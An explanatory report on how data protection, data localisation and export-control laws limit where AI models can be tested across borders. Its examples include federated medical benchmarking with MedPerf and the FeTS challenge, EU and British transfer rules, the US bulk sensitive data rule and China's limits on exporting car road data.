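# Data sovereignty and the legal limits on where AI models may be tested

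## What crosses a border when an AI model is tested

An AI evaluation is an attempt to find out what a model can do, or how it behaves, by giving it tasks and recording its responses. Developers run evaluations on their own models. Academic groups also run them, as do hospitals deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool and, since 2023, government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government bodies care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and want to test them before public release, a practice known as pre-deployment testing.

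The companies that build frontier models are based in very few countries, chiefly the United States and China, but the testers and the data they want to use come from many more. One test can easily involve a model in Virginia, testers in London and medical records in Lyon, and a different country's law may govern each. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for other areas, such as advertising, police work or the arms trade, so the rules often don't suit AI testing well.

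### What a test moves

Technically, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which together with the model's code are enough to run it. Anyone with a copy can use the model, change it or remove its safeguards. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights on machines they control and offer API access, which lets customers send prompts over a network and receive answers. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models locally.

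When a tester and a model are in different countries, testing through an API sends the test questions across the border while the model's weights stay where they are. If the tester receives a copy of the weights instead, the weights cross the border and the questions can remain in the tester's country.

| What moves | For example | Law that can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy on the tester's own machines | Export controls, trade-secret law, licence terms |
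| API access | An account for a tester abroad | Export controls, sanctions, the developer's terms of use |
| Test questions | A bank of unpublished exam items | Copyright, confidentiality agreements, official secrecy |
| Data about people | Scans, letters, street footage | Data protection, data localisation, medical confidentiality |
| Transcripts | The record of prompts, answers and actions | All the law that covers the questions and the answers |
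| Results | Scores, a written assessment | Non-disclosure agreements, official secrecy |
| Testers | An engineer who visits or logs in | Immigration law, security clearance, export controls |
| Computers | Rented servers, specialised chips | Export controls, procurement rules, the law of the provider's home country |

Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so a conversation in a Californian meeting room can count. The controls can also apply to the model itself, as they did in the American order of June 2026 on two Claude models.

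Testers also have a reason apart from the law to guard test questions. A developer that has the questions in its logs could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score would then be little evidence of its ability.

Transcripts are often the most difficult item to send across a border. They contain the questions, the answers and any personal data in either. If the model did well at a dangerous task, the transcript also contains the dangerous answer, which is one reason tests for nuclear-weapons knowledge take place inside classified networks.

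### Where the data sit, and whose law reaches them

People in this area use three terms almost interchangeably, although they mean different things. Data residency is a requirement, in law or contract, to store or process data in a stated place. For example, a hospital's contract may require its cloud supplier to use servers in Frankfurt. Data localisation is a legal requirement to keep certain data inside the country, sometimes with a ban on sending copies abroad. China applies such rules to some of the data that cars record on its roads. Data sovereignty is a state's authority to apply its own law to data. That authority may extend to data stored in another country if the state can give orders to the company that controls it.

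Politicians use "sovereignty" more loosely. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a Chinese usage, in which sovereignty belongs to the state, with a European one that includes choice and agency for society as a whole. The security motives it identifies behind national AI programmes include the narrower fears that a foreign government will obtain data through its own courts or compel a foreign supplier to cooperate.

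The standard example of a law that reaches data stored abroad is the American CLOUD Act of 2018 (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Its core provision, section 2713 of Title 18 of the United States Code, applies to providers of communication or remote computing services. They must meet their duties to preserve or disclose a customer's data if the data are within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are "within or outside of the United States". A provider therefore can't refuse a demand simply because the data are on a server in Ireland. Section 2713 doesn't create a new kind of demand; other sections of the same chapter set out what the authorities may ask for and how. An American cloud company can comply fully with a European data residency clause and still have to hand the data over.

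France has argued for years over its national health data platform, founded in 2019 to open health records to research, including AI research. The government put the platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, a 2025 report by a French Sénat committee of inquiry, called that choice an outright error "if not a political fault". According to the committee, Microsoft was to host the data for only two years, and a French alternative would have taken five to eight months longer to set up. When the committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without French consent, he replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it."

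Microsoft gave a fuller answer under oath on 13 May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified that the CLOUD Act does not give bulk access, and that a demand for content requires a judge's approval and probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a specific serious crime. She said Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, and that its "EU Data Boundary", complete since 2025, is meant to keep customers' data within the European Union and the neighbouring EFTA states. She also pointed out that the EU's own e-evidence regulation of 2023 lets a member state's authorities order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

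These are fair points, and European critics tend to skip the last one. But these arguments concern how often disclosure happens, and the senators had asked whether anyone could rule it out. The arguments also cover only the CLOUD Act. A separate text from the Sénat lists two intelligence instruments, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, as further ways for American authorities to compel a provider. A probable-cause standard for criminal evidence offers no reassurance about those.

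France's data protection regulator refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset to the platform because of the reach of American law, Marchandon reported for Reuters in April 2026. That month the government chose a new host, Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecommunications group Iliad. *France moves public health data from Microsoft to French cloud provider* (Leistner, 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider European effort to depend less on American suppliers. The new platform should be running by early 2027.

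One remedy is to use a supplier that is not American. Another is to leave the American company with nothing useful to disclose, since section 2713 covers only data in its possession, custody or control. The customer can encrypt the data and keep the keys, or a European firm can run the American software on machines that the American company does not operate. The French senators disliked the European-run arrangement because the American supplier could still cut off the technology.

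### The European rules on sending personal data abroad

Unlike the CLOUD Act, which concerns a state's access to data held abroad, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the export of personal data. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes the GDPR as treating every such export as a potential escape from its protections. The regulation allows exports by one of three routes, in a fixed order of preference.

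The easiest legal way to send personal data out of the EU is under an adequacy decision. The European Commission examines a country's laws, its regulators, the access its authorities have to data and the redress it offers. If the Commission finds protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, personal data can go there as if to another member state. By September 2026 the Commission's list had the European Patent Organisation and sixteen countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the United States. Australia, India, Singapore and China were not on the list.

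An adequacy decision can also cover less than the list of approved countries suggests. Canada's decision covers only commercial organisations subject to its private-sector privacy law. The American decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, covers only companies that certify each year to the Department of Commerce that they follow its principles. Neither decision covers personal data sent from a European laboratory to a government institute in Ottawa or Washington, because the institute is not a company, and this leaves a gap for joint testing between governments.

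The American decision is also the least secure. The EU's Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, the latter because it found American surveillance powers disproportionate and redress for Europeans insufficient. The present framework dates from July 2023 and had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Philippe Latombe, the French parliamentarian who chaired the hearing at which Microsoft testified, sued to have the framework annulled. The General Court ruled against him on 3 September 2025, and he has asked the Court of Justice to set that judgment aside, according to the notice of appeal on EUR-Lex.

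A second threat to the framework is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The court upheld the president's removal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the promises companies make under the framework. The EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission for a review. Officials on both sides told Duball's audience of privacy professionals that they saw no practical effect. They may be right, but officials defending the framework would be unlikely to say otherwise while a case is pending.

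Without an adequacy decision, an exporter needs safeguards, most often standard contractual clauses. These are contract terms, drafted by the European Commission, that bind the recipient to European obligations. The exporter must also assess whether the destination's law would make the clauses ineffective and, where American surveillance law applies, add technical measures.

The last option is to use one of the exceptions in Article 49, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned, the performance of a contract with that person, or important reasons of public interest. These exceptions suit occasional transfers, not a benchmark that sends thousands of prompts and does so again for every new model.

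Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a destination must protect personal data to a standard "not materially lower" than Britain's. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects this to make outbound transfers easier than under the older test of essential equivalence. The same standard applies when an organisation relies on Britain's model clauses, which are either the International Data Transfer Agreement or an addendum to the EU's clauses.

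Whichever of the three routes a tester uses, they still need a lawful basis for using the data, such as consent or a public task, and must meet stricter conditions for health data.

### When a prompt or a transcript is personal data

These rules apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A real patient's discharge letter is personal data, but a maths problem or a record of an invented patient is not. The letter may still be personal data after the name is deleted if the date, the town and a rare diagnosis together identify one person.

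A transcript can contain personal data even when the prompts did not. A model may reproduce details about a real person from its training data or make up false ones, and a false statement about a named person still relates to that person. Models that act as agents make this more likely, because when one uses a browser for a research task, its log fills up with names and email addresses that nobody chose to include. The tester's own account name and network address may also be personal data if they appear in the log. To know whether the transfer rules apply, a tester therefore has to check the outputs as well as the test set.

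### Four ways to arrange a cross-border test

The simplest arrangement is to send the data to the model. The tester puts the questions and any accompanying records into prompts, and the model processes them on the developer's machines, so the weights never move. The transfer rules apply in full, and the developer receives a copy of the test. This arrangement is illegal where a localisation law bans exporting the data.

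Testing a model where the data is held avoids moving the data but creates other problems. With enough hardware, a hospital can download an open-weight model and test it on its own records without any of them leaving the building. The developer of a closed-weight model has to send out the weights, its most valuable file, possibly across a border where export controls apply. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, partly addresses this. It lets the model run on the hospital's premises without the hospital being able to copy the weights.

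Testers can also go to the model by visiting the developer or logging in to its systems, where they may see more than an ordinary customer would. They need visas and sometimes security clearances, the deemed-export rule may apply to them, and they will probably sign an agreement about what they can take home. Under the GDPR, making personal data available to a recipient in another country is a transfer, so an outside tester who logs in from abroad and only reads records on a screen triggers the same rules as one who downloads them.

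In federated testing, each side tests at home and shares the results. Scores cross the border, but they are seldom personal data unless they come from a very small group of people. Neither side can read the other's transcripts, so an odd result is hard to explain. The two sides must also define what they measure in the same way. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules of Britain, South Korea, China and Singapore and notes that even "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition. Two institutes could therefore each report a pass rate for protecting privacy but have tested different things.

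### A British test of an American model

Suppose a British government institute wants to know whether a model gives sound advice to people claiming welfare benefits. It takes 400 real letters from claimants and removes the names, but keeps the dates, towns and family circumstances because the advice depends on them. The letters are still personal data. The model belongs to an American company that runs it in a data centre in Virginia. The institute will store the transcripts in London.

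1. **Before anything moves.** The institute prepares the letters in London. There is no transfer yet, but British data protection law already applies, and the institute needs a lawful basis for using claimants' letters in this way.

2. **Prompts, London to Virginia.** This is probably what British law calls a restricted transfer. The regulator's three-step test for deciding the matter is in the ICO's *A guide to international transfers* (2026); broadly, what counts is whether British law covers the sender's use of the data and whether a legally separate organisation abroad receives them. If the company has joined the Data Privacy Framework and its British extension, the transfer can go ahead on that footing. If it has not, the institute needs the British model clauses and an assessment that protection will not be materially lower. A contract with the company's British subsidiary could change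 the answer, since the subsidiary may then be the one making the transfer.

3. **Logs in Virginia.** The company now holds the letters, within reach of American legal process. If it passes flagged prompts to a contractor in a third country, the rules on onward transfers follow the data there. How long the logs last, and whether the company may train on them, depends largely on the contract.

4. **Answers, Virginia to London.** The British transfer rules cover data going out, so they do not restrict this leg. American export controls could, if they covered access to the model. The weights have stayed in Virginia throughout.

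5. **Storage in London.** Any residency requirement is satisfied. If the transcripts are on the institute's own machines, there is no cloud provider for the CLOUD Act to bind. If they are in the London region of an American cloud, section 2713 applies to the provider just as it would in Virginia.

6. **Transcripts, London to Washington.** CAISI asks to see the transcripts. This is a new transfer to a new recipient, and CAISI, not being a company, cannot join the Data Privacy Framework. Britain's *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, the relevant chapter of its GDPR, offers public bodies a legally binding instrument between them, or an administrative arrangement that the regulator has authorised. The exceptions are narrower for a public authority than for a business: when it exercises its public powers it cannot rely on consent, on a contract or on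 its own compelling interests. Important reasons of public interest remain, if domestic law recognises the interest in question.

The institute could avoid most of this by sending CAISI only the scores, or by writing 400 fictional letters at the start. Almost none of the data protection law would apply to fictional letters, though the contract and any export controls still would. But fictional letters would probably have fewer contradictory dates and half-explained family quarrels than the real ones, and coping with those was a large part of what the institute wanted to test.

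## Medical AI tested inside hospitals in several countries

Invented records are an even poorer substitute for real ones in medicine than in welfare advice. A diagnostic model's errors can depend on a hospital's make of scanner, its mix of patients and the habits of its radiologists, which are all hard to simulate. Because real scans are hard to export, medicine is well suited to federated testing.

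The best-documented case is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition for models that segment brain tumours, meaning they mark the exact parts of a scan that show tumour. It focused on glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer rare enough that no single hospital sees many cases. In 2022 the organisers used MedPerf, an open-source testing platform, to send 41 models to hospitals on six continents. MedPerf comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

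### From a hospital's scans to a score

In *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) divide the work of benchmarking among four parties. A benchmark committee designs the test, hospitals provide the data, developers provide the models, and the operator of the MedPerf platform runs a central server that records who has run what. The server stores neither patient data nor models.

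The committee first defines the clinical task, the kind of patient to include, how to label the scans and which measures to use for scoring. It then supplies the software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so the software should behave the same way on any machine. One container prepares the data, one holds a reference model for trial runs, and one computes the scores.

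Each hospital downloads the preparation program and runs it on its own scans. The program converts them to a common format, checks for corrupt files and computes summary statistics. The hospital is responsible for labelling the scans and for checking that it may use the records lawfully and ethically. For FeTS, preparation meant aligning every scan to the same brain atlas and removing the skull. The organisers then asked the hospitals' experts to correct tumour outlines that existing models had drawn.

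Preparing the data causes a lot of trouble. MLCommons (2026) reports that in past studies some hospitals' data did not match the types the program required, and other hospitals misread the instructions, so the program's developers had to help them remotely. A follow-up study of patients who have already had treatment now uses a chain of smaller containers to prepare the data. A hospital can restart the chain at the step that failed, and the chain pauses at one point until someone at the hospital has reviewed the tumour outlines.

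Meanwhile, the developer puts its trained model in a container that takes a prepared scan and returns a prediction, uploads the container to an online registry, and asks the committee to admit it to the test. FeTS added a safety check because each hospital would be running outside developers' code alongside its patients' records. The German Cancer Research Center first ran every submission in an isolated computing environment, partly to guard against malicious code.

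The hospital's copy of MedPerf downloads the model, verifies it and runs it on the scans. The scoring program then compares the predictions with the hospital's labels and writes a results file. The model and the scoring program can both run offline, which makes it easier to establish exactly what data leaves the hospital. The results go to the central server only if the hospital approves them, and the committee's policy determines who sees the combined figures.

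The instructions for the follow-up study give an idea of what approval involves. The Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology group (RANO) runs the study with MLCommons, and 51 institutions had joined by August 2024. According to RANO's *Running Evaluation (Command Line Interface)*, a hospital with 50 patients, each scanned twice, should expect about ten hours for the compatibility test and 33 more for the remaining models. The software then displays each model's results and asks for confirmation before uploading them. Staff can skip this confirmation by adding "-y" to the command. The instructions call the displayed results "too long", so the safeguard depends on how carefully staff read them.

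The scans stay in the hospital, but the server receives an average score, summary statistics about the dataset, a digital fingerprint of it and, in the follow-up study, reports on progress in preparing it. When something breaks, RANO asks the hospital to email its log files to an engineer at MLCommons. The FeTS organisers also needed separate scores for each patient, because they ranked the models case by case.

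### What the FeTS challenge found

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 results. The test covered 2,625 patients at 32 institutions, with data from 17 countries. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed nothing to the models' training. Scans from the other eight came from the test set of an earlier competition, BraTS 2021, and were already held centrally by the organisers, so the testing was only partly federated. Of the 41 models, 36 also came from BraTS 2021 and five were new entries, the best of which finished seventh.

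The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the area the model marked, Ŷ, with the area the experts marked, Y:

Dice = 2 × |Y ∩ Ŷ| / (|Y| + |Ŷ|)

If the experts mark 100 points as tumour, the model marks 80 and the two agree on 72, the score is 144/180, or 0.80. A perfect match scores 1. Two human experts marking the same scans typically score about 0.83 against each other, averaged over the parts of the tumour.

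By that standard, most of the models did well at most hospitals. The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most of them. But scores were clearly lower at several hospitals, and they varied much less among the best models than among hospitals. A hospital choosing among the leading models would therefore learn more from testing them on its own patients than from their overall ranking. Models also failed badly on individual patients at hospitals whose other patients had been in the training data, so adding a hospital to the training set didn't reliably prevent these failures.

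In *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, Mitchell (2026) reports a more recent example with a wider gap, in which an unnamed model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another.

The high FeTS scores warrant some caution because the experts in the federation started with outlines from earlier segmentation models and corrected them. One of those models was built with nnU-Net, a framework that many competitors also used. Experts who correct a plausible outline may leave some of its mistakes in place, and a competitor that makes the same mistakes would get credit for them. Zenk and colleagues don't measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

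The test was harder to run than it appears from the protocol. Setting up the software at all the sites took several weeks, and the organisers sorted out problems by email and video call. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the best-known container software, so the organisers converted every submission to another format. Five institutions could run only some of the models, largely because the older entries did not work on their graphics cards, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking. Computing time was not an obstacle, since one graphics card could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

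### Combining results from different hospitals

Suppose three hospitals test the same model and report its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly identifies.

| Hospital | Patients with the disease | Patients the model identified | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| B | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

Pooling the patients from all three hospitals gives a sensitivity of 0.872 (1,090 of 1,250), while the plain average of the hospitals' figures is 0.767. Both are correct. The pooled figure is the chance that the model identifies a patient drawn at random from the whole group, 80% of whom come from hospital A. The plain average measures performance at the average hospital.

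Hospital C could not tell from either figure that the model performs worse there. Its result comes from only 50 patients, so the true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.72, but even 0.72 is below the results at the other two hospitals. This is the one finding that should stop hospital C from buying the model, and it is missing from a report that gives only a combined number.

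FeTS gave every hospital in the ranking equal weight. Zenk and colleagues ranked the models within each hospital and then averaged the ranks, so that the hospitals with the most cases would not decide the winner. The drawback is that a hospital with very few cases, and therefore a noisy ranking, counts as much as one with hundreds.

Sensitivity is easy to combine across hospitals because it is a ratio of two counts, and each hospital can send both. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can't be combined this way. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose the model scores every sick patient 0.9 and every healthy one 0.6 at hospital A, but 0.5 and 0.2 at hospital B. Each hospital reports a perfect AUC of 1. But sick patients at B score lower than healthy patients at A, so if the two hospitals have the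 same number of sick patients and the same number of healthy ones, the AUC for the combined group is 0.75.

The general formula makes the problem clear. If hospital i has Pᵢ sick patients, hospital j has Nⱼ healthy ones, and P and N are the totals, then

AUC (combined) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Pᵢ × Nⱼ) / (P × N) × Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the probability that a sick patient at i scores higher than a healthy patient at j, with ties counting as half. A hospital can work out only its own term, Aᵢᵢ. With 32 hospitals the formula has 1,024 terms, and the site reports supply 32 of them.

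The hospitals can avoid this problem if each one reports how many sick and how many healthy patients fall into each band of scores, such as 0.50 to 0.55. The committee can then reconstruct the combined curve fairly closely. Narrower bands give a better reconstruction, but they also hold fewer patients.

Reporting results for a very small group puts privacy at risk even without names. If a hospital has only one eligible patient, the average it reports is that patient's value. Repeated reports can also reveal one patient's value at a larger hospital. If a hospital reports in March that its 20 patients have an average age of 50, and in April that its 21 patients have an average age of 51, the new patient is 71. Common remedies are to withhold figures for small groups or to add random noise, but both make the results less informative for the smallest hospitals.

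### Whether keeping the data at home satisfies the law

Federated testing draws on federated learning, a method for training models. In an account of the follow-up study, MLCommons describes federated learning as "keeping the system compliant with data protection regulations" because nobody shares the raw data. This is roughly right for laws that restrict exports, such as a ban on sending hospital records abroad, because the records never leave the hospital.

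But the hospital still needs a lawful basis for running a new model on its patients' scans, even on its own computer. Karargyris and colleagues write that technical safeguards should not replace legal obligations. They hope a standard set of terms will speed up the paperwork, since agreements to share hospital data often take several months or more.

The benchmark committee may have duties too. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for personal data even if it has no access to them. A committee that decides which patients to include, what to do with their scans and why looks a lot like a joint controller, the GDPR's term for a body that shares this responsibility.

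Technical support can also expose patient data abroad, even when the computation is entirely local, because the people who maintain the system often work elsewhere. If an engineer in Indiana sees a patient's scan during a video call with a hospital in Munich, the transfer rules apply, as they would to a remote login. Log files can also contain patient identifiers if the software's developers were careless.

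### Labels and errors that outsiders can't check

The scores are reliable only if the labels are accurate, and each hospital makes its own labels. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share labels for 1,201 patients with the FeTS organisers. One organiser reviewed them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and, in 43 cases, blood labelled as tumour. Excluding these cases did not significantly change the results. However, the organisers could check only the labels that hospitals were able to share, and had to trust the rest.

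Part of the check can be automated. Zenk and colleagues found that the 20% of cases with the lowest Dice scores contained 54.4% of the cases with major label errors. Each hospital could use low Dice scores to pick out its own suspicious cases without showing them to anyone. This would miss nearly half of the cases with major errors, though, and it works least well where the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

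Hospitals also differ in how they code their data. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compares MedPerf with other platforms and gives it only partial marks for harmonising data, because each benchmark has to supply its own conversion program. MLCommons has considered having a central pool of experts label every hospital's scans remotely. That would make the labels more consistent, but it would also let people in one country look at patients' scans in another, which federated testing was meant to avoid.

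The models' errors are just as hard to examine. The FeTS team listed some typical failures, such as mistaking an unrelated abnormality for the swelling around a tumour, or missing a small spot separate from the main one, but it found these by looking at scans in the part of the test set that it held centrally. For most of the federated scans it had little more than scores, so when a hospital's results were poor, it often could not tell whether the scanner, the patients or the labels were responsible.

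### Why language models are harder to test this way

MedPerf protects patients' data better than it protects the model. The hospital receives a working copy of the model, and only the contract stops it from keeping or reverse-engineering that copy. This risk hardly mattered for FeTS, because most of the competitors were academic teams that published their methods, but it would matter to a company whose business depends on its weights.

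Mitchell describes a version of MedPerf on Google's cloud that uses secure enclaves to hide the model from the data's owners, the patient data from the model's owners, and both from Google. The tests therefore run on an American company's machines instead of the hospital's own.

Open-weight language models avoid the risk of model theft because their weights are already public. Hospitals in many countries do not let staff use outside language-model services with clinical data, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026). University Hospital Bonn therefore runs open-weight models on its own computers, in a service open to more than 10,000 employees. In a one-week pilot with its radiologists, tasks that stayed close to a source text carried less risk than tasks that required the model to write something new, such as a conclusion from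 a list of findings.

Tests at more than one hospital have begun, but on a much smaller scale than FeTS. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared fifteen models on radiology and pathology reports in three languages, from three institutions in three countries. The models came close to expert performance at turning free text into structured data.

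*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* found a sharper difference between sites when it tested whether a language model could predict which emergency patients would come back and need admission. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, the model beat the best conventional method. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a simple statistical formula using the structured fields of the record did just as well as the model and cost much less to run. Testing at only one hospital would therefore have led to the wrong advice for the other. The formula probably matched the model at Vanderbilt because the structured fields were more informative there, giving an AUC of 0.799 on their own, compared with 0.723 in New York.

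Some work described as federated is further from hospital practice. *Pub2FedIE* (2026) trained language models to extract information from clinical notes, using three collections of records to represent three hospitals. Pooling what the models had learned improved performance a lot on one collection in one setting and slightly reduced it on another. The experiment did not involve the approvals, incompatible graphics cards or video calls that took up much of the FeTS organisers' time.

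Karargyris and colleagues propose to include models available only through an API by sending the hospital a container that passes each record to the developer's service and collects the answer. They argue that some cloud services already guarantee compliance with health privacy law. That may be true, but the patient data still leave the hospital, so the method loses its main advantage and only the scoring remains federated.

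### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, lets testers work with the records themselves inside a controlled system. As adopted, it will require hospitals and other data holders to make most kinds of health data available from 26 March 2029 for approved secondary uses, meaning uses other than treating the patient. Genomic and clinical-trial data will follow in 2031. The approved uses include testing and evaluating algorithms as part of health research, and the regulation explicitly mentions AI systems.

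A tester will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. If the body grants it, the hospital's records will go into a secure processing environment, a computer system where the tester can analyse the records but not remove them. The records will be anonymous unless the tester can show that the work requires pseudonymised ones, which have a code in place of the name. The tester may not try to identify anyone and may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics, after the access body has checked them. Patients have a right to opt out.

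Unlike MedPerf, this moves the records out of the hospital and lets a public body make the final decision about what leaves. But a tester with a permit for the right data could look at the individual cases a model got wrong, which the FeTS team mostly could not do. The environments must keep personal data in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. Countries outside the EU cannot apply to join the cross-border network until 2035.

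This arrangement seems to exclude API-only models. Sending a patient's record from the environment to a developer's server would take personal data out, and the regulation lets testers take out only non-personal data. A developer that wants its model tested there would probably have to let it run inside the environment, which means trusting the environment's operator with the weights.

### The American rule on bulk sensitive data

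The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in effect since April 2025, is a national security measure. As issued, it restricts only dealings with six "countries of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) and with companies and people tied to them. It applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months, and to human genomic data on more than 100. The rule applies even if the records are encrypted or anonymised, whereas the GDPR does not cover anonymised records.

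An American hospital may not sell or license such data to a covered recipient. It may give such a recipient access through an employment, investment or supplier contract if the hospital meets federal security requirements, but this does not extend to bulk genomic data. The rule exempts some research, including work under federal grants and clinical investigations that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. An unpaid academic exchange may also fall outside the rule, because it mainly targets commercial dealings.

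An American hospital might want to test a diagnostic model from a company in Shanghai on 12,000 patients. If the company sends a container and gets back only overall scores, it never has access to the records, and the rule should not prevent the test. If its engineers log in to fix a fault and can see the records, they have access. If the hospital instead sends the records to the company's API, it is giving a Chinese supplier bulk health data and would at least have to meet the security requirements. A test the size of FeTS would not reach the threshold for health data, but a language-model test on a large hospital's discharge letters could reach it within a year.

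The rule doesn't require anyone to keep data in the United States, and a hospital can share records with a partner in Britain or France. If the hospital sells or licenses the records, the contract must forbid the partner from selling or licensing them to a country of concern.

Models can also carry data out of the country. In one of the rule's examples, a company licenses a chatbot to customers that include a covered person, knowing that the chatbot can reproduce the American health records it was trained on. The Justice Department treats this as a prohibited sale of the records. An American developer that licenses a medical model to a hospital in Beijing for testing would therefore need to know how much of its training data the model can reproduce.

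## Driving software in China and road data that may not leave

Like the American rule on bulk health data, China's limits on exporting road footage are based mainly on national security. A car with driver-assistance software films whatever it passes, including barracks and ministries. Developers need this footage because a system that drives well in California may misread a bus lane in Shanghai.

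The best-known case is the American carmaker Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes using a neural network trained on video from customers' cars. Despite the name, a driver must supervise it constantly, which makes it Level 2 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5.

### The laws that cover road data

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" inside the country, meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or the public if leaked. A company must now pass a government security assessment before exporting any important data. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. A company that receives an American demand for data on a Shanghai server may therefore be unable to obey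 both countries' laws.

The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers data about identifiable people. A company can export such data by passing a security assessment, signing a standard contract with the recipient or obtaining a certificate from an approved body. The number of people the data covers largely determines which of these options the company may use.

Trial rules for the car industry followed in the same year and named the kinds of car data that count as important. According to *行稳致远*, an analysis by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, some of these categories had no numerical limits, so companies struggled to export even harmless data. Eight government bodies issued more detailed guidelines in January 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, data stored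 in China count as exported if someone abroad can access them. A clip on a Shanghai server is therefore exported if a Tesla engineer in California opens it.

China's surveying and mapping rules also count a car's collection of coordinates, images or laser scans of its surroundings as surveying, which requires a licence. Foreign carmakers generally work through a licensed Chinese partner, and Tesla's is reportedly the technology company Baidu. To export such data, a company needs approval under the mapping rules before it can apply for the security assessment. According to 段 and colleagues, exports by this route are rare because licensed firms normally do all this work inside China.

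### When footage becomes important data

The 2026 guidelines list 51 types of data and 29 rules for deciding when they are important. These are the rules that matter most for driving software:

| Data | Important if |
|---|---|
| Footage or images of real roads, and anything generated from them | There are at least 2,000 hours or 10 million images |
| Test scenes, training data, exterior video, radar data and location tracks | They come from at least 100,000 vehicles in China |
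| Flows of traffic, people or goods | They reflect the economy of a prefecture-level area or larger over at least 30 days |
| A complete road junction | The data span more than a month |
| Faces and number plates outside the car | The shortest side is at least 32 pixels for a face or 16 for a plate |
| Military zones, defence firms and government offices at county level or above | The data show them or make it possible to infer them |

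Ten test cars driving eight hours a day would reach 2,000 hours in 25 days. Tesla's customers passed the 100,000-vehicle limit long ago. The company sold 389,905 cars in China in the first ten months of 2026 alone, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

Blurring faces and number plates helps with only one row of the table. A simulated junction built from restricted footage is also restricted, so a company can't avoid the rules by sending its engineers in California a virtual copy of a Shanghai street.

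The guidelines can also restrict software. Source code and algorithm parameters count as important data if, for example, they appear on China's export-control lists or might affect the industry's competitiveness. The competitiveness test has no numerical threshold, and 段 and colleagues advise companies to argue each case individually. Tesla could therefore find it difficult to bring a driving model it trains in Shanghai to California. The guidelines exempt algorithms preinstalled in a car if nobody can extract and use them.

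### What China relaxed between 2024 and 2026

Under rules from 2022, exporting personal data on 100,000 people required a security assessment. New provisions in March 2024 raised that threshold to a million people in a calendar year, though Chin and colleagues still give the old figure in their four-country study. Companies that export data on fewer than 100,000 people no longer need an assessment, a contract or a certificate. The assessment threshold for sensitive personal data is 10,000 people, and operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment for any number. These exemptions do not cover important data.

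The 2026 guidelines added exemptions for security flaws and incidents that a company has already reported to the authorities, and for the source code of software updates filed as part of a recall. The time and volume limits in the table also relax the rules for cars, which often had no such limits before.

Companies in free-trade zones can export any data not on their zone's restricted list. This doesn't help much with road footage, since the Beijing Municipal Government's list includes whatever the 2026 guidelines define as important. Huld concludes in *China’s New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* that little in the guidelines is fundamentally new and that foreign carmakers are still very likely to hold important data.

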